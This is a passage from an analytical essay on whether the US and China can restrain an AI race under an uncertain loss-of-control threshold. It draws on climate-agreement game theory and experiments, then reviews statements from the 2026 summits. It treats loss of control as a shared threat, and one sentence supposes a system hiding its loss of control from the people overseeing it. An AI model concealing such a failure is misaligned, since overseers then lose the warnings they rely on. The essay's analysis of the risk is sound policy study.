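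Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning an AI race is worth 10 to a state, losing is worth 0, and the danger of the race reduces the value for each side by 6 whoever wins. With even chances, racing is worth 5 − 6 = −1 to each, so both would sign a ban. Once one state knows it will win, racing is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to it, so it will refuse the ban unless the other offers it something worth at least 4.

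*Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements* (Kolstad 2005) uses payments of this kind to measure how difficult an agreement is, and finds in a simple model that uncertainty about costs and benefits makes agreement easier. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin 1998) reaches a similar result for three countries. Countries are more alike before they learn how a problem will affect them, and similar countries form coalitions more readily. Better scientific information may therefore hinder an agreement if it arrives before countries sign.

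*Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad, 2003) summarises a model by Helm, which is the closest to the case of two rivals. In the model, two countries cooperate while neither knows how it will fare, and stop once they know. Kolstad thinks a two-country model is hard to generalise to many countries, but that isn't a drawback when there are only two rivals.

These results are not very robust. Finus and Pintassilgo (2012) say in *International environmental agreements under uncertainty* that later papers confirmed the harmful effect of learning. But in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Fujita extended Na and Shin's model from three countries to any number and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning the facts. Fujita traces the disagreement to one of the model's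 assumptions.

A bigger problem for AI is that the veil hides who will gain, while the danger threshold is an unknown of another kind. If both states' systems become uncontrollable at the same level, learning where that level lies doesn't reveal a winner. Kolstad's 2003 paper keeps the two kinds of uncertainty apart and reviews earlier work on the second, which is mostly pessimistic. Richard Cooper, for instance, studied the history of international agreements on public health and concluded that countries rarely cooperate while the costs are certain and the benefits are not. Kolstad's own model finds that uncertainty by itself makes an agreement smaller, and that learning can change its size in either direction. (An agreement between two states can't get smaller without disappearing.)

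Governments can also draw opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty. In 2001, President George W. Bush cited incomplete scientific knowledge as a reason for opposing the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The European Commission acknowledged that uncertainties remained but still called for urgent action.

Shared uncertainty supports an early agreement between AI rivals, but only while neither thinks it knows who will win. It stops working as soon as one state believes it has a safe lead, even if that belief is wrong.

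### How an unknown threshold undoes cooperation

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, asks whether fear of a catastrophe can make countries cut emissions when nobody can force them to. In the model, each country chooses how much to cut. Deeper cuts cost more per unit, and each unit benefits every country slightly by slowing warming. If total cuts fall short of a threshold, every country suffers a catastrophic loss.

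When every country knows the threshold and the loss is large, each does its share if the others do, because doing slightly less would bring on the catastrophe. If the others do very little, a country has no reason to do more, because its effort would be wasted. This is a coordination game in which success and failure are both stable outcomes, and a treaty only has to get countries to the successful one.

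If nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, a country that does slightly less raises the chance of catastrophe only slightly. It keeps the whole saving, while all the others share the added risk. When every country reasons like this, the coordination game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect in the model, because a risk-neutral country can use the expected loss.

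Barrett's numerical example has 20 countries and a threshold of 600 units, or 30 per country. The group should avoid the catastrophe if each country would otherwise lose at least 50, but self-interest sustains the effort only if each would lose at least 421. If the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610, the loss that justifies collective action rises only to 55, but Barrett puts the loss needed for self-interest to sustain that action at 8,703.

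That last number looks too high. To be sure of safety, each country would now contribute 30.5 units. A country that contributed one unit less would save about 29.5 and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, so a loss of 590 should be enough to deter it. For a range of 550 to 650, the same calculation gives a loss of 3,150, compared with 78 for the group. The argument still holds, but a little uncertainty does much less damage than Barrett's table implies.

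However, Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014), in *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty*, find that more countries may join a treaty when the uncertainty is endogenous, meaning that it depends on what the countries themselves do. In their model, full cooperation is possible only under this kind of uncertainty.

### Experiments on either side of the dividing line

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the theory on people. Players who knew the threshold almost always avoided crossing it, even when they were unsure how much a catastrophe would cost them. When they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

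In their next experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how the amount of uncertainty about a threshold affects cooperation. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05, but each member lost €15 if the group's total fell short of a threshold. The students first announced non-binding plans for their contributions, then made a single choice. In the groups with an uncertain threshold, a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold after the students had chosen.

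An expensive chip costs its buyer a net €0.95, since €0.05 comes back. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/w, which is worth €15/w to the buyer. The chip pays for itself only if w is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Below that width, a player has a selfish reason to help cover the whole range, provided the others do too.

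| Possible thresholds | Width | Result for ten groups | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | Four were certain to avoid it; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | None avoided it; one group lowered the risk by 7% | 18% |

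The drop between widths of 10 and 20 is very sharp and comes where the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that people will contribute nothing beyond the dividing line, but they still gave significantly more than that, largely in cheap chips.

People also contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was no threshold at all. *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports that groups contributed an average of 49 chips when there was no catastrophe to avoid, 77 when the threshold was somewhere from 100 to 200, and 151 when it was known to be 150. (The two threshold results match the earlier table so closely that they probably come from the same students, so they shouldn't count as a second confirmation.) Fear of an uncertain catastrophe made people contribute more, but the average fell short of 100 chips, the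 point at which contributions would have started to reduce the risk.

Michael McBride found in a 2006 theory paper that more uncertainty can raise contributions if what people stand to gain is valuable enough. In the chip game, for example, if a catastrophe cost each player €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would move to about 158. Players who faced a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 could then sustain contributions of 200 chips, whereas they would need only 150 with a known threshold.

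### Unknown odds and late warnings

Rival governments watch each other over years, so a game with a single choice may be too harsh a test. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) put students in groups of six, gave each student €40 and let them contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. Everyone saw what the others had given. If the total missed the threshold, each player lost 90% of their remaining money.

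Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew only that it was a multiple of €20 from €0 to €240, all equally likely. The remaining groups didn't know the odds, a condition economists call ambiguity. A student in another room had spread 52 balls over the possible thresholds without knowing what the balls were for, and one of those balls would determine the threshold. This condition is the closest of the three to the situation with AI, where there is no agreed probability distribution for the danger threshold.

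*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell) reports on nearly the same game, played in dollars by 240 participants. In some groups, an unexpected announcement before the sixth round narrowed the range.

| Experiment | What the players knew | Average total | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dannenberg and colleagues | 120 | 121 | 100% |
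| Dannenberg and colleagues | 0–240, equal odds | 101 | About 42% |
| Dannenberg and colleagues | 0–240, unknown odds | 83 | Depends on the balls |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | 120 | 119 | 90% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | 0–240, equal odds | 101 | 42% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | 0–240, then 84–156 | 109 | 38% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | 0–240, then 108–132 | 124 | 61% |

The 42% is mostly not a failure of cooperation, because certain safety would have cost these groups all their money. A group's expected earnings were highest when it contributed a total of about 100, which gave it a 46% chance of safety in Dannenberg and colleagues' version, and the groups contributed almost exactly that. Purely selfish players would have stopped at 40 or less. With equal odds and repeated rounds, then, uncertain groups came close to doing what was best for them collectively, which is much more encouraging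 than the one-shot results.

Groups gave less on average when the odds were unknown. Their totals ranged from €26 to €118, and 40% of players said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3% when the threshold was known. The difference between known and unknown odds was not statistically significant once the analysis controlled for the groups' first proposals and first-round contributions, so it is less certain than the averages suggest.

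A group's first-round contributions predicted its later ones well, with correlations of 0.72 under equal odds and 0.78 under unknown odds. When the odds were unknown, the players' proposals for a group target predicted very little. This suggests that if two governments can't estimate the odds of danger, an early sacrifice would do more to start mutual caution than a joint declaration.

The warnings in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment helped only if they were precise. Narrowing the range to $84–156 made no clear difference. Narrowing it to $108–132 raised contributions significantly. The chance of safety also rose, from 42% to 61%, though with ten groups per version that could be luck. Groups still mostly aimed for the middle of the range. Another $2 from each player would have brought the average group to $132, which guaranteed safety, but only two groups in ten gave that much.

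### Small steps towards an unknown line

The following example and its numbers are invented, not taken from these papers, and it uses the capability index from the first section. Two states know only that the danger threshold lies between 60 and 140, with every value equally likely. Each index point is worth 0.1 to the state that gains it, and each state loses 4 if the threshold is crossed.

Assume that a crossing shows at once, so a state that has safely reached x knows that the line is further on. Assume also that the state weighs its gains step by step, and keeps what it gained before a catastrophe. The line must then lie in the remaining 140 − x points, and the chance that the next point crosses it is 1/(140 − x). If the state counts only its own loss, the next point is worth taking as long as

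0.1 > 4/(140 − x)

This holds until x reaches 100. No single point along the way carries a risk above 2.5%, but together they carry a 50% risk of catastrophe. If the state also counted its rival's loss, the total loss would be 8 instead of 4, and the state would stop at 60 without taking any risk.

If both states knew where the line was, they would stop just short of it, because the next point would gain them 0.1 and lose them 4 for certain. They would give up little capability, since they would still reach about 100 on average across all the places where the line could be, and they would run no risk.

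The rival makes the problem worse if capability matters mainly for the lead it gives. Suppose each point of lead is worth 0.1 to the leader and takes 0.1 from the other state. A state that climbs alone from 60 to 100 can expect to gain 3 from its lead and lose 2 from the risk, for a net gain of 1, while the state that stays behind loses 5. If both climb together, neither gets a lead and each loses 2. In this two-player version of Barrett's prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by climbing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both stayed at 60, where neither loses anything.

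The outcome also depends on whether the range is wider than 4/0.1 = 40 points. If the two states could narrow it below that, say to 85–115, each would stop at 85 out of self-interest. With a wider range, each would stop 40 points below the top of the range.

Now suppose the state can advance only by a large leap, from 60 to 110, and gains nothing if the leap crosses the line. It has a 37.5% chance of gaining 5 and a 62.5% chance of losing 4, for an expected value of about −0.6, so it would stay at 60. If it could move one point at a time, it would be willing to advance to 100, despite an even chance of ruin along the way. In this mechanism, uncertainty deters large leaps better than small steps, though a leap from 60 to 90 would still be worth taking.

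The same reasoning weakens the spread rule. State B, with a best guess of 130 and a spread of 40, estimated a 0.23 risk in moving to 100 and held back. But that figure includes the chance that the line lies below 90, where B already is. If B has been safe at 90, and crossing the line would have had visible effects, B can rule out that possibility. The risk of moving from 90 to 100 then falls to about 0.08, well below B's break-even risk of 0.2.

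If B moved one point at a time, with the same gains and losses as above, it would stop only at about 142, beyond its own best guess for the line. The total risk, measured from the start of the climb, would be about 62%. With a spread of 10, it would stop at about 119, after a total risk of 13%. So greater uncertainty can make a state refuse one big step but go further in small ones, because it spreads the danger over a longer range and each small step adds little risk.

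These results depend on the two assumptions. If a catastrophe also wiped out everything the state had gained since 60, the state would stop at 80, having run a 25% risk of catastrophe. A loss of control also might not show at once, particularly if a system hid it. A state that had reached 90 without visible trouble would then have learned much less than it thought, and would underestimate the risk of every further step. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it released many slightly better models and took each release without visible trouble as evidence that the next would be safe.

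### From climate games to two AI rivals

According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, large emitters such as the United States and China may face a coordination game rather than the usual prisoner's dilemma, because each would gain by cutting emissions if it were confident that enough others would. But the paper adds that an uncertain threshold would bring back the prisoner's dilemma for them as well.

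That dilemma is less likely with only two players. Barrett notes that cooperation can survive an uncertain threshold if there are few countries, the range is narrow and the loss is very large. In the example above, a state that counts only its own loss stops at the near end of any range up to 40 points wide, and one that counts both states' losses stops there for ranges up to 80. If ten states would suffer the catastrophe, a state that counted all their losses would do so for ranges up to 400. Each of two rivals bears half of the total harm, so selfish caution comes much closer to what both need than it would among ten.

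The size of the loss matters even more. If each state lost 8 instead of 4 in a catastrophe, each would stay at 60 out of self-interest alone, even with the full range of uncertainty. A government that equates loss of control with extinction could easily count the loss as that large, but one that pictures an expensive accident probably wouldn't, and would face the small-steps problem in full. A larger prize for winning has the opposite effect, since doubling the gain per point cancels a doubling of the loss.

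In Barrett's model, a treaty among up to three countries can also achieve full cooperation where self-interest alone would fail, at least when the threshold is known. However, the model assumes that countries carry out what they sign, on the grounds that international law makes treaties binding. Two rival militaries may not trust each other that far, especially if they can't see into each other's laboratories, whereas the players in the repeated experiments could see every contribution.

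Emission cuts add up, so nine careful members of a group can partly make up for a careless tenth. The danger of losing control of AI depends more on the most capable system anywhere, so a single overconfident rival is more dangerous than it would be in a climate game. But a known threshold is also more effective for AI, because a state at the edge of a known danger has its own reason to stop, whatever it expects from its rival. A country that expects others to miss a climate target has no reason to make an effort.

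All these experiments gave every member of a group the same information about the threshold. Two governments could both be very unsure and still have different ranges in mind. Suppose one thinks the threshold is somewhere from 60 to 140 and the other thinks it is from 80 to 160. By the rule for small steps, the second state would continue to 120. The first would then see a 75% chance that its rival had ruined them both, even though their ranges are equally wide.

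An uncertain danger does little to deter small steps, so Barrett wants countries to create a penalty that doesn't depend on knowing where the danger begins. The model is the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by threatening to restrict trade with countries outside the treaty. Barrett also jokingly suggests a Doomsday Machine that would set off a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a specified level. For AI, the threat of sabotage under MAIM could serve a similar purpose less destructively, but only if both states knew which step would trigger it.

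## What American and Chinese statements show about the three estimates

Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to have published a figure for any of the three estimates. Outsiders have to infer what each government believes from the public record of speeches, press remarks, summit texts and essays, mostly from 2026.

Such inferences are weak, because leaders choose their public statements for effect. A government might warn about AI because it is afraid, or because it wants more say over international rules. As an invented example, suppose a government that privately fears loss of control would publish a warning 60% of the time, and one that doesn't would publish it 40% of the time. A rival that initially thought there was a 50% chance that the government was afraid should raise that estimate only to 60% after reading the warning. Silence can be even less informative. If the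 rates were instead 30% and 10%, silence should lower the rival's estimate only from 50% to 44%.

### What the 2026 summits agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). At talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents, but the talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The system was meant for incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

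Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
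| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, probably because the two teams had already discussed AI at trade consultations before the summit, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports.

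It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 8 October a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the responsible department (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). On 10 November Bessent said in a speech that the two countries had begun work on a new round, which was meant to protect both from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings (Sputnik, 2026, *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话*). The agenda included how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). On 24 November a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still gave November as the date. No meeting seems to have been publicly reported by 5 December. It may have been delayed by a few weeks, or the two sides may have met without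 announcing it.

The presidents' third meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not defined "minimum" (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*).

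Neither point appears in *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026), the readout from China's state news agency Xinhua. There, Xi asks the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump asks for cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The most specific commitment from Shenzhen therefore rests on American accounts. It also has more to do with autonomous weapons than with loss of control, since a commander could approve every strike while a laboratory at home lost control of a more advanced system.

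The communication channel relates more closely to loss of control, but a week after Bessent's speech neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). It also shares a drawback with the confidential channel to defenders in Ding's model: a warning reveals the sender's progress, and here it goes straight to the rival. Former officials cited by Chow say the talks would benefit Washington by giving it this kind of insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, but Beijing may report as little as possible for the same reason.

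### Where each government puts the danger

The strongest Chinese statement on loss of control is *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its author, writing as Qing Yuan, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the term more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". Qing Yuan adds that AI risks cross borders and that no country can contain them alone, which is close to the premise of shared-fate restraint.

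It is harder to say how far the essay reflects policy. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom jacquesthibs cites, no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger words about existential risk. Even so, readers could take the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. The journal's website repeated the sentence about human survival on 27 November, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so it is unlikely to have been a mistake. Xi's words at the summits were milder. In Washington on 24 September he said that the development of AI should remain "always under human control" (ABC News, 2026, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*). A leader could say that out of fear of extinction or simply out of a wish for reliable machines.

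The remedies in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), the website's separate essay on building a fair system of global AI governance, do not sound like a response to an imminent catastrophe. The essay recommends that governments draw red lines and keep AI under human control, but also leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Because rival blocs won't reach full agreement soon, it recommends that they begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It does not call for a slowdown or specify where the red lines would be. Qing Yuan may think that the danger is still distant, or that the two powers trust each other too little to start with the hardest subject. The essay blames falling trust on countries that impose export controls.

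Trump sounded much less worried in September. Asked on 10 September whether he feared AI would cause human extinction, he said he wasn't worried at all and that his concern was losing the AI race (华侨网, 2026, *离谱！特朗普：人类灭绝？我就担心中国*, a Chinese-language summary of a CNBC report). Three days later he described such fears as "things that won't happen" (Mills, 2026, *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*). Taken literally, this means no level of capability is dangerous enough to matter. By November he was speaking of "joint guardrails", and jacquesthibs quotes him as saying "It may be too super" about superintelligence.

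That remark is hard to interpret because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use the term for all AI, without changing the legal definition. When Trump says that he and Xi discussed superintelligence, he could mean systems far beyond human ability or AI of any kind, including customer-service chatbots.

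An American negotiator proposing a limit on superintelligence in the older sense would now need another word for it. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese text published a day later uses "AI" throughout the passage on the dialogue, so Beijing has apparently not adopted the term.

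One Chinese outlet, the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, did raise the missing definition. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, its 2 October discussion of the November agenda, it proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. It argued that later coordination would be impossible without this. Such an agreement would be a step towards a common threshold, but it wouldn't settle how capable a system has to be before a serious loss of control becomes likely.

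Chinese companies and researchers have been more open about where they expect AI to lead. Thompson (2026) interviewed several specialists for *How China Thinks About AI*, and they disagree. Sheehan says that Americans fit every development into a story about approaching AGI, whereas China's political leadership judges new evidence without assuming that AGI is approaching, and values AI chiefly for its use in industry. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks Chinese firms take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, though he calls himself an outlier. Some evidence supports him. A leaked transcript from May 2026 shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed to building AGI, and jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

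jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now expect AGI but not superintelligence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, also quoted by Thompson, finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine human-level AI emerging slowly, through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion of software. Qian suspects that each country expects the future its own resources favour, since China has factories but is short of chips, while the United States has chips but is short of factories.

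If these impressions are right, the two sides could disagree about the most developed candidate for the danger threshold. Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention. This is almost exactly the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja treat as the threshold. A laboratory that expected the process to level off at roughly human ability would see it as an efficient way to do research, while Hendrycks and Khoja see it as the beginning of the danger. American laboratories also pursue automated research, so the difference lies in what people expect from it.

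This is evidence about companies and scientists, and part of it is one writer's impression. A company could also expect superintelligence and prefer not to say so. The record on the two governments contains little beyond a phrase they share, "human control", which is too little to tell whether their thresholds differ.

### Who is ahead

Trump said in September that the United States led China by about a year, and called that a large lead. "We are leading China, and all others," he wrote on social media a few days later (ABC News, 2026, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*). Bessent said in November that Chinese-made chips were "probably many years behind".

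Chinese commentary tends to stress how fast the gap is closing. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), an essay on AI's development and governance, Zhou Li argues that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing. Zhou's broadest evidence is a comparison of 189 models by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July, came fourth, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhou also cites a cybersecurity test on which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, beating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.

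The cybersecurity result covers one kind of task, and someone arguing the opposite could pick other tests. The overall ranking is more informative, but fourth place could mean a few weeks behind the leader or most of a year. Neither result includes systems that companies have not released. Trump also did not explain how he arrived at his figure of a year.

These claims are more compatible than they look, because a country can be many years behind in making chips and much closer in models. Its developers can train on imported or rented chips, find more efficient methods and learn from models that others have released. ABC News reports that Washington accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. In making that accusation, Washington admits that the model gap can shrink faster than the chip gap. Computing power still matters for future progress,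 and Thompson describes China as significantly behind in both computing power and building data centres. On 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to widen that gap by further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad.

Zhou, however, reports a common view in the industry that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on growth. If so, a lead in chips will be worth less than Bessent's remarks imply.

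It is also hard to judge danger from a lead measured in months without converting it into a distance from the threshold. Suppose the best American systems stand at 100 on the index from the first section and gain 20 points a year, and both governments put the danger threshold at 110 with a spread of 10. These numbers are invented. A one-year lead puts China at 80 and the risk from its systems at 0.001, while a three-month lead puts it at 95 and the risk at 0.07. The risk from the American systems is 0.16 in both cases. Because the leading country is nearer the threshold, an American who believed in a one-year lead should worry mostly about American laboratories.

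Trump instead uses the lead as an argument against heavy regulation. In the game from Roussel and colleagues, a leader can often afford to pause because it will probably win anyway. A leader that still prefers to race must think the danger is small, the lead isn't safe, or second place would be terrible. Trump's remarks in September fit all three. He dismissed the risk of extinction and said the United States would be in a very bad position if it lost.

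Bessent has suggested that the American lead in AI makes diplomacy possible. In May he said he didn't think there would be talks with China on AI if China were ahead (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He expected the United States to write its own practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". This reverses the veil-of-uncertainty argument that rivals agree most easily while neither knows who will win. If Bessent is right about his own government, a narrowing gap could make Washington less willing to talk even as it made the two sides more alike. He may also have been defending the talks to Americans who see any agreement with China as a concession.

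The public record shows that the two sides agree that the United States leads. American officials say so, and even Zhou, who has every reason to praise Chinese models, describes a narrowing gap rather than a Chinese lead. Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They expect American companies to deal with the hard problems of alignment and security first, and plan to build on that work. The two sides disagree about the size of the gap and how fast it is closing, or at least emphasise very different things.

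The fast-follower view can weaken shared-fate restraint, because a company that expects somebody else to reach the danger first has little reason to look for it. Not looking would be sensible if the leader's accident served as a warning, but not if it ruined both countries.

### How sure each side sounds

Trump's September statements express no doubt about extinction. American officials have sounded equally sure about the opposite danger, a Chinese victory in AI. In Thompson's interview, Sheehan summarises Bessent as saying that it would be "all over" if the United States lost AI to China, because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan doubts this and reports that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept.

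Qing Yuan admits ignorance more openly in the *Qiushi* essay, writing that the most advanced autonomous agents show signs of continual self-evolution and that traditional assessments can hardly predict the limits of what they can do. The companion piece on remedies describes AI's prospects as highly uncertain, with no mature experience of governing it to copy. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argues that unless incidents are reported, nobody will have the cases needed to work out how the risks develop.

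If Beijing's leaders are that unsure, their spread is wide, and by the spread rule in the confidence section they should be reluctant to take a large step. But the same writers want room for industry to experiment. This fits the finding that uncertainty did little to stop a state that advanced in small steps, one point at a time. It also fits an official essay that uses "uncertainty" as a polite way to ask other countries not to impose their rules.

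Beijing's reply to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the hardest statement to classify. In a September essay, Amodei called for slowing AI development on safety grounds. He wrote that controlling the pace of frontier development worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chip sales. China's Foreign Ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

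The ministry's complaint about "fearmongering" seems more likely to have been an objection to the chip restrictions than a confident denial of the danger. In the sentence ABC News quoted, the ministry listed confrontation and competition beside fearmongering and didn't say whether Amodei was right about the risk. Two months after the ministry's reply, *Qiushi* printed a warning about human survival much like those of American alarmists, although Chinese officials may have changed their minds in between, or the ministry and the journal may differ. Within days of the reply, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security forum in Beijing that the need for cooperation on AI was growing. Later that month, China described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

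Americans disagree among themselves at least as much. In the same month that Trump dismissed extinction, a safety researcher at Anthropic gave a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, as ABC News reports. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said he strongly expected the current pace to continue into self-improving AI and feared nobody was prepared for the consequences. Members of Congress had already introduced a bill to halt advanced AI development until the federal government had safety rules. A Chinese analyst trying to judge how confident Americans as a whole were could find support for almost any answer.

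Trump's tone softened in November, but he still opposed strong rules. He told the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The same day, he told NBC that he and Xi favoured minimum guardrails. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University had argued before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, and that the two presidents needed only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. By that standard, Trump and Xi had converged a little by November.

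The two sides' displayed confidence therefore diverged. In September the American president ruled the danger out, and two months later a Chinese journal admitted it couldn't see the limits. We can't tell from such statements whether their held confidence differs. A willingness to delay would be better evidence, but neither government appears to have postponed anything because it was unsure about losing control. The slowdowns of September 2026 came from American companies, when Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic and Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI.

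## Which disagreement damages restraint most, and which can be corrected

Suppose two states, A and B, agree about everything. Both put the danger threshold at 110 with a spread of 20, and each is considering a step to 100. Each estimates the risk at 0.31, above its break-even risk of 0.2, so both hold. Below, one of B's estimates changes at a time. All the numbers are invented, as before.

| Change in B's estimates | Distance from the line, in spreads | Risk B sees | What B does |
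|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0.31 | Holds |
| Line at 130 instead of 110 | −1.5 | 0.07 | Steps |
| Step lands at 80 instead of 100 | −1.5 | 0.07 | Steps |
| Spread of 10 instead of 20 | −1 | 0.16 | Steps |

Any one of these changes is enough to end the restraint. Raising the threshold and lowering the landing point have the same effect because the formula uses only the distance between them. A state usually knows where its own step will land, so an error about the landing point is more likely to concern its rival's project.

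The spread's smaller effect doesn't show that confidence matters less, because the choice to halve the spread was arbitrary. If B's spread fell to a third of its original value, the risk would also be 0.07. B would take the step even after much smaller changes, if it moved the line to 117 or its spread fell just below 12. A ranking of the three disagreements therefore can't rest on this arithmetic. It has to rest on what states do when they hold a mistaken estimate and how easily anyone can correct it.

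### The case for the threshold

A state that expects no danger for many steps has no shared fear to restrain it, and inspecting its rival won't create one. If B puts the danger threshold at 150 with a spread of 20, it estimates a risk of 0.006 for a step to 100. Even a full inspection of A's data centres would leave that estimate unchanged, because it does not depend on A's position.

In Root's race model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but without existential and systemic risks they end up sabotaging each other. "Wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes each make the rivalry worse. Existential and systemic risks could make cooperation possible, but a government that doesn't believe in them is, in effect, still playing a game without them.

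*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes the history of arms control as evidence that extreme shared risks can lead even rival powers to cooperate. It adds that states may still refuse to limit themselves if they can't trust others to do the same. Verification makes it safe for states to keep an agreement, but a state that doesn't fear the danger may have no reason to make one.

A government that isn't worried about loss of control could still hold back for other reasons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China, mainly to prevent loss of control, but points out that a halt would also reduce the risks of misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability. A government that joined for one of those reasons might leave the agreement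 once it found another way to deal with misuse or unemployment, even if the danger of losing control had grown.

### The case for position

Two states that agree about the danger can still misjudge each other, and their agreement can make a misjudgment more harmful. A government that thinks the danger threshold is remote can watch its rival advance fairly calmly, while one that thinks it is near may treat a rumour of a breakthrough as an emergency.

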